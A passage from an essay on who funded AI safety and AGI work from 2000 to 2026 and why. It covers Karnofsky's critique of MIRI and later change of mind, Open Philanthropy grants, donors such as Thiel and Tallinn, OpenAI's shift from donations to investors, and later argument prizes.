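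### The organisation

Since the Institute was attempting something new, Karnofsky had to judge it largely by its people, and they did not impress him. They had written an enormous amount without clearly answering any of his three objections. Two of their best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to agree with them. The staff appeared to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up. He had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but thought they proved no more about Yudkowsky's own rationality than good essays on basketball would prove about his skill as a player. The staff also seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI.

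GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky was also concerned about a theft from the Institute. It had lost $118,803, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for 2009, and had never given a public explanation that satisfied him. Muehlhauser said two former employees had taken the money. By July 2012 the Institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars.

Muehlhauser conceded most of the complaints about competence. He posted a list of what the Institute had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. It had also ignored its accountant's recommendations. When he became director and phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody at the Institute had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that many of his reforms came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit.

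Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, writing that many of the changes had cost very little and that the real obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality". He also admitted that when he began as an intern in April 2011, two months after Karnofsky's interview, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, and that at least one other person there had felt the same.

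Yudkowsky explained that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that donors had kept it going long enough to find someone who could. This argument for supporting a badly run charity works only in hindsight, because a donor in 2010 could not have known that Muehlhauser would turn up.

Karnofsky thought that withholding money from the Institute would probably do more for its mission than giving it, since the loss might force the staff to improve. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk could set money aside in a fund for later. He said he would change his mind if the Institute won more impressive endorsements or achieved more, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of any official reply. Muehlhauser answered that reforming the Institute would be easier than starting a new one. Two readers gave $3,000 and $1,100 in response to his reply.

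### Karnofsky changes his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (6 September 2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had gone from "being a skeptic" of supporting work on the risks of advanced AI to "being an advocate". He published a longer account the same day, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

For years he had wondered why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed the Institute's arguments. He assumed that the experts had strong objections that they hadn't bothered to publish, and his best guess was that these objections concerned the difference between tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the subject or were afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the danger.

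Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014 and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that the problem was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the strong objections he had imagined did not exist. He now believed that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject.

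He had also learned more about machine learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring a reward, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but less than before.

Karnofsky had misread the experts' silence, which is evidence against an idea only if they have thought about it. The AAAI's panel had expressed scepticism in 2009 without giving an argument, and the Institute had told him in 2011 that Tallinn had looked for a rebuttal and found none. He could have searched for one himself that year. He wrote "I hope to recognize it faster" about the next cause as promising as this one.

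Karnofsky's social circle had changed too. He was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had argued with him in the comments on the 2010 post and now worked with him. Karnofsky considered this change a relatively minor influence. People aren't good at judging such influences on themselves, but outsiders can check most of the other reasons he gave.

### Grants with reservations

On 6 September 2016, MIRI (2016) announced a $500,000 grant for the coming year, the largest it had received up to then. The money came through Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. The grant was about equal to the Institute's total annual spending when Karnofsky interviewed its staff.

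Open Philanthropy made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". It had arranged reviews of five of the papers and results that MIRI considered its best from 2015 and 2016. All five belonged to "Agent Foundations", MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal agent would reason and decide. According to the summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the organization's technical advisers thought that this research had limited potential to reduce the risks compared with other approaches. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning, which is how AI has developed so far.

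Open Philanthropy gave anyway because MIRI had described the problem early, might do better research in future, and was helping to increase the supply of research on AI safety. It kept the grant small partly because a larger one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017).

Most of the later grants were much larger. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018) records $150,000 to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years. A grant of about $7.7 million followed in 2020, and the total had passed $14.7 million by July 2022.

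In 2012 Karnofsky had warned donors against supporting an organisation just because it was the only one working on a cause they cared about. Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI in 2016 came fairly close to that. By then he had a higher opinion of MIRI's management, and his opinion of the cause had changed even more. But the advisers' opinion of its research was close to his own in 2012, when he had expected its theories to end up irrelevant.

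## Who gave money from 2000 to 2026, and why

Karnofsky explained at length why he changed his mind. Most other large donors gave their reasons in a sentence or two, often in a quotation that the recipient chose for a fundraising page. How they used the rest of their money is therefore useful evidence of what they believed.

### Thiel and leverage

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, came closest to being the single rich backer Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1996. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he offered the Singularity Institute $100,000 in matching funds in February 2006 and half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. His foundation eventually gave the Institute more than $1.6 million.

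The Institute quoted Thiel's reasons in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*. He wanted research on how to make AI friendly to people, and he thought the staff had done a phenomenal job with very little money. Like an investor, he cared most about "Where can a small amount make a big difference?", which he called leverage. In the donor's calculation, leverage is a claim about d, the difference a gift makes. The claim was reasonable in 2006, when hardly anyone else was paying for this work. A gift of $100,000 was a large sum for a charity that had recently been collecting $10 a month from enthusiasts. The claim gets weaker as a field grows.

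A donor can give for the sake of leverage without thinking that AI is close. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* reports that, after a lecture on his book *Zero to One*, someone asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk was. He answered that AGI would be like aliens landing on Earth, but that it seemed very distant, so he worried less than Musk did. Thiel gave money even though he held a mild version of the objection that AI is too hard.

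He made many other long-shot bets. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* reports that in 2006 he pledged $3.5 million in matching funds for anti-aging research. That was 35 times what he offered the Institute that February. In December 2010 he invited about 200 people to hear from eight unusual nonprofits, including the Institute and a group that wanted to build cities at sea. Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* reports that he promised to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per group.

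Thiel later remembered the Institute differently. In a talk transcribed by New Savanna (2023), he said it had pushed an "accelerationist utopian technology" but had turned into something "Luddite" by the time he got back in touch around 2015. The accelerationist description fits the Institute of 2000 fairly well, but by 2006 the Institute had been saying for at least two years that safety had to come first, and the quotation it used from Thiel was about making AI friendly. Perhaps he gave with the earlier Institute in mind and took less notice of what its bulletins said.

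### Tallinn reads the argument

Jaan Tallinn is the best example of a donor who gave because he found the argument convincing. He came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009, looked for a good rebuttal, and by December 2010 was matching other people's donations to the Institute.

Kahn (2020) instead writes, in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that an early investment in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry. The dates make this unlikely, and it seems more likely that the worry led to the investment. DeepMind was founded only in 2010, and Tallinn wrote, in a comment quoted in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, that he missed its first funding round and joined the second and third, ending up with about 1% of it. He was already paying for safety work by then.

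He has since given to a wide range of recipients. He co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, one in each Cambridge, and has given MIRI at least $500,000. He also gave Faculty AI, a London company, about $750,000 in cryptocurrency in 2018 and 2020 to work on bias, privacy and transparency in AI systems of the time. He told Kahn that techniques for seeing how a medical program reaches its answers might also reveal the intentions of a machine smarter than people. Many critics who call extinction risk a distraction want the same research for other reasons.

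Tallinn keeps most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, and he has tied his giving to its price. His minimum for 2024 was the value of 20,000 units of ether at the year's lowest price, or $42 million, and he reported $51 million in grants that year. His giving has grown since 2010 more because he became much richer than because the argument became more convincing.

### Two funders and a conference in 2015

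In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, one of the two organisations Tallinn had co-founded, held the Puerto Rico conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind. Within two weeks Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promised the institute $10 million for safety research.

Musk said he gave money because leading AI researchers were saying that safety mattered, and he agreed with them. Like Goertzel's prospects, he relied on experts, but these experts recommended research on safety, and he funded it.

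That July the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, with roughly $1.2 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI one of its main causes in 2016, when Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more and thought that too few people were working on the risks. A donor could find a 10% chance persuasive and still think that transformative AI was probably a long way off.

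Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, call Open Philanthropy the main grantmaker in mitigating extreme risks from AI and put its total giving in the field at $330 million by 2023. The money paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations. The 2017 grant to OpenAI was about 9% of the total, and all the grants to MIRI together came to less than 5%. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it wanted to advise other donors as well as the couple who had funded it.

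### DeepMind finds a backer

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman also wanted to build AGI, but they asked for investment, and at first they had little more success than Goertzel. Hassabis later said finding the initial money was "very hard". Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), written by an angel investor, defends the people who said no, pointing out that the company had no product and no revenue. An investor could raise this version of the difficulty objection without a view on whether AGI is possible. An investment fund has to pay its own backers within about ten years, so AGI that arrives in 2040 is worth almost nothing to it.

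Thiel had already shown that he didn't mind long waits. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced him to Hassabis and Legg. Hassabis spent a year preparing for the meeting and decided to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. At a party at Thiel's house, he brought up the tension between the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value with different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*.

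Yudkowsky had decided that nobody should build AGI without a theory of Friendliness, yet he helped DeepMind, a new AGI company, find its first big investor. He wasn't raising money for DeepMind, and its founders, particularly Legg, took the risks seriously. But this introduction may have done more to speed up AI than all the Institute's research spending in those years.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for around $600 million. Company records analysed in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* show that Thiel's Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares, or 27%, while Hassabis held 21%. If every share earned the same, the fund's stake brought in about $164 million. Thiel had given the Institute roughly as much as he first invested in DeepMind, but those gifts earned him no financial return. After 2014, anyone with a believable plan to build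 AGI could point to that sale and had much less reason to ask for donations.

### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI's founders sought donations because they wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI, and thought a nonprofit would be freer to put the public first. Hagey (2025) traces part of the idea to conversations between Thiel and Sam Altman about how fast DeepMind was progressing. In its announcement, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015), OpenAI named Altman, Musk, Thiel, Reid Hoffman and others as donors. It said they had together committed $1 billion, but that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

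The number was partly meant to impress. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk emailed them that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide. OpenAI (2024) published the email after Musk sued the company.

The donors gave about 14% of the pledge in cash. In a later post about its structure, OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing discounts and credits worth at least $100 million.

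Reports of how much Musk himself gave OpenAI vary widely. Campos and Schiff write that he donated $1 billion, but that was the amount the whole group pledged. Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given $100 million. The court record of his lawsuit is more reliable. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* puts his gifts at about $38 million, made up of $12.7 million in office rent and quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, which implies about five such payments. Under questioning in April 2026, Musk agreed: "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." He had avoided the question several times before the judge told him to answer, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He added that his reputation also had value, and Ruwitch (2026) reports that he valued his total contribution at more than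 $100 million.

Even so, $137 million was more than five times what Goertzel had asked for in 2010. Donors had finally funded a serious attempt to build AGI, but within two years the people running it decided that donations could not cover the remaining cost.

### Why OpenAI turned to investors

In a February 2016 email, included in a collection published by OpenAI, its research director Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas and that large computer clusters mattered less than top people. Researchers at AGI-09 had similarly doubted that $100 billion a year would help. If Sutskever had been right, donations might have been enough to fund the research.

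By early 2017 OpenAI's leaders had tried to estimate how much computing an AGI would need, and concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed that they needed that much. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* reproduces notes of a September 2017 call in which he talked about moving from a nonprofit to some kind of company without losing the "moral high ground". He and the other founders then disagreed over who would control the company. Musk stopped his quarterly gifts, left the board in February 2018, and wrote that December: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

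The remaining founders first tried to find more donors. As Musk left, OpenAI announced several new ones, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency developer Jed McCaleb, who were both also large donors to MIRI. The goal for 2018 was $100 million. OpenAI raised just under half of that, according to trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Altman testified in May 2026 that this was far short of what they needed, The Mendocino Voice reports.

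In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a nonprofit-controlled company that could take investors' money. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. The first investors, who included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would keep anything beyond that. That October Altman said OpenAI would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably", according to Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019).

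| When | Money for OpenAI | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | $1 billion | Pledged by a group of donors |
| From 2015 | $137 million | Cash gifts received |
| 2019 | Over $100 million, then $1 billion from Microsoft | Investment |
| 2021 | $2 billion from Microsoft | Investment |
| January 2023 | $10 billion from Microsoft | Investment |

The stated reason is well supported. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, 73 times all the cash donations it ever received, and the estimate proved much too low.

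But the need for capital was not the only reason. In private notes quoted in the court order, Brockman asked himself in September 2017 what would get him to $1 billion. In November, after he and Altman had told Musk that they would stay with the nonprofit, he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and a few days later that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The need for capital explains why OpenAI took investors, but not why the founders kept reassuring Musk, their largest donor.

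In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had paid to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". When OpenAI's for-profit company opened, the nonprofit transferred all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to that company.

Musk sued OpenAI and told the court he had been "a fool" who gave free funding to what became an $800 billion company, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late.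 The judge accepted the finding on 18 May. Because it concerned only timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI misled its donors.

The donations did leave the charity with valuable assets. Under a deal completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds shares in the company. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued them at about $130 billion, or roughly $950 for each dollar of cash donated. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Foundation planned to give $1 billion, less than 1% of those holdings. By comparison, the nonprofit had cut its spending from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the company took over the work.

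Musk now also builds AI with investors' money. He founded xAI as a for-profit company in 2023. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether being for-profit created a safety risk at xAI too, he said yes.

### Paying people to disagree

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its position on AI. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about Pascal's Mugging in 2010, ran the fund.

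The fund published its own probabilities, the kind of estimate Kruel had asked the Singularity Institute for 12 years earlier. It put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. It also estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI was developed by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone who persuaded the fund to move this second figure below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000, rising to the full $1.5 million for a move below 3% or above 75%. A panel of forecasters with good records would also judge entries, in case the fund was too attached to its own views to recognise a good argument against them.

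Nobody won a prize, because FTX collapsed in November, six weeks before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. FTX had been using its customers' deposits. The prizes, which had seemed extravagant, were small compared with the $500 million that FTX and its sister company had invested in Anthropic that spring, over 300 times the top prize.

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for essays on when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 entries and chose six winners, two at each of three prize levels from $25,000 to $50,000. All six gave reasons to think AGI was further away or less dangerous than worried people supposed.

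Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish shared the top level with an argument from interest rates. People who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so if investors expected advanced AI within 30 years, long-term interest rates should already have been high. Rates were low, so the three concluded that the market expected neither outcome. This clever test measures what investors believe, and investors were late to recognize AI's potential. They have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into it.

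The other top prize went to Quintin Pope, who argued against an analogy between AI and human evolution. Our ancestors' abilities grew rapidly in a short time, and some people fear that an AI's might do the same while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope answered that humans advanced so quickly because culture let them pass on what they learned, instead of each generation starting almost from nothing. He argued that AI training already keeps what it learns, so AI won't get the same sudden gain.

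Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament that the funder considered the best recent challenge to its own views. In 2022 the Institute had asked 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on various risks, to estimate the chance of several catastrophes and then try to persuade each other. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Hardly anyone changed their estimates, though participants argued for months and could earn money by being persuasive.

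This is the best evidence on how much argument alone changes minds about AI, and it is discouraging for fundraisers. But they don't need to persuade the typical reader, because one rich person in a thousand reacting as Tallinn did can be enough to fund a small field.

Open Philanthropy did not cut its AI giving after the contest. It could have found the winning essays good and still kept most of its programme, because a 3% chance of extinction is more than enough to justify safety research at the scale it was funding. To change its giving, someone would have had to lower its estimate of the risk by a factor of about a hundred, or persuade it that the research was useless, which was not one of the contest's questions.

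### A thousand dollars to one

Microsoft's investment in January 2023 was 30 times everything Open Philanthropy had given for AI by that year. Across the whole field, rough estimates suggest that investors put at least 1,000 times as much into AI companies in 2025 as donors gave for AI safety. Crunchbase, which tracks startups, counted about $200 billion of investment in AI companies that year, while most estimates of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 and 2025 fall between $100 million and $200 million a year.

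The ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. AI companies pay for a lot of safety research, and a good safety paper costs far less than training a large model. But the companies choose which research to fund, so a donor who wants someone to study an awkward question, such as whether a company should stop, still has to find the money elsewhere.

### What made the giving grow

The Atkinses, Thiel and Tallinn all gave before the deep-learning boom of 2012, when AI looked stuck to most experts, so visible progress in AI cannot explain these first gifts. They were responding to an argument, to people they knew, or to both. Even after its successful fundraisers of 2011, the Institute had trouble finding new money, and Louie (2011) had to appeal again to its usual readers in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*.

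Progress in AI explains more of the later giving. Musk and Open Philanthropy began giving after DeepMind's programs had learned to play video games from the screen and Google had bought the company. Far more people began giving after ChatGPT was released. But progress seems to have influenced donors mostly through other people's opinions. Musk cited researchers, and Karnofsky said that researchers' reactions had mattered more to him than any particular result.

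New wealth explains the amounts given. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists ten contributors who have given at least $500,000 each, out of 4,488 donors since 2000. Four of the ten made their money in cryptocurrency. One of these four, an anonymous donor, gave tokens worth $15.6 million in May 2021, when prices were near a record. That is about as much as all of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI combined.

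The oddest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. He gave the Future of Life Institute a huge number of Shiba Inu coins, a joke currency whose creators had sent him half the supply without asking. The institute recorded the gift at $665 million, twice what Open Philanthropy had given for AI in total up to 2023, though it could not have sold so many coins at full price. Better arguments for AI safety don't explain why the gift came when it did.

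Social ties probably do a great deal to explain why these people chose AI. Wealth doesn't explain it, since most people who got rich from cryptocurrency gave AI nothing. Yudkowsky knew Thiel, Thiel talked to Altman, and Tallinn helped start the institute that Musk and Buterin gave to. Amodei was close to Karnofsky and attended the dinner where OpenAI's founders planned it. Campos and Schiff describe a small community whose members share a blog, a philosophy and often a city, and quote critics who call it a near-monoculture. But ties and arguments are hard to separate, because people mostly hear an argument from someone they know, and few people outside this circle would have offered to read 50,000 words about Friendly AI.

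My best guess is that arguments persuaded a few unusual donors and their friends, and that rising asset prices then made those few people very important. The same thing could soon happen on a larger scale. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company is preparing to go public. Much future safety funding may therefore depend on the share price of a company that builds advanced AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* (2026) describes similar worries about the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company it is supposed to control.

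### Who still declines

In 2002 Yudkowsky asked readers not to suggest the Ford Foundation or Bill Gates as donors. Both now fund work on AI, though not the kind he wanted.

In October 2025 the Ford Foundation joined nine others, including MacArthur, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, in promising $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI. It covers democracy, education, culture, jobs and security, and its leaders say a handful of companies shouldn't decide how AI changes people's lives. The Gates Foundation and others back NextLadder Ventures, which plans to spend $1 billion over 15 years on tools, many of them using AI, that help poor Americans find work, housing and benefits.

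The first programme alone comes to $100 million a year, about as much as the low estimate for all philanthropic spending on AI safety. These foundations clearly don't think AI is too trivial or too far off to fund. They rarely explain what they turn down, so it is hard to know how many considered extinction risk and rejected it. Yudkowsky's old complaint about narrow interests fits fairly well, since each foundation found a part of AI that matched what it was already doing. Lumina funds education, for example, and Mellon funds the humanities. Fear of looking foolish is a weaker explanation now that prime ministers and Nobel laureates talk about extinction.

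Some rich people have a more general objection to giving. *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Thiel urged Musk to leave the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, saying that Gates would pass the money to left-wing nonprofits. Thiel's objection wasn't about AI, but the fear of losing control of one's money to people with other aims is close to what Musk says happened to him at OpenAI. This is a good reason to be careful with requests to fund building AGI in particular, because a project that succeeds becomes so valuable that the people running it have a strong incentive to change the terms.

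Thiel has become the most prominent early donor to turn against the cause. In August 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the frightening story about AI was more compelling than the hopeful one, and that effective altruists were "winning the arguments", as quoted in *Thiel on AI and racing with China*. He did not start giving again. He worried that frightened people would accept a world government strong enough to stop AI, which could also stop everything else and might never give up its power. *EA as Antichrist* connects this view to the philosopher René Girard, who thought that would-be rulers could use concern for victims as a tool.

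Thiel now thinks safety work does more harm than good, as Goertzel's anonymous reader thought about building advanced AI. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Thiel said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example, according to recordings that reporters obtained.
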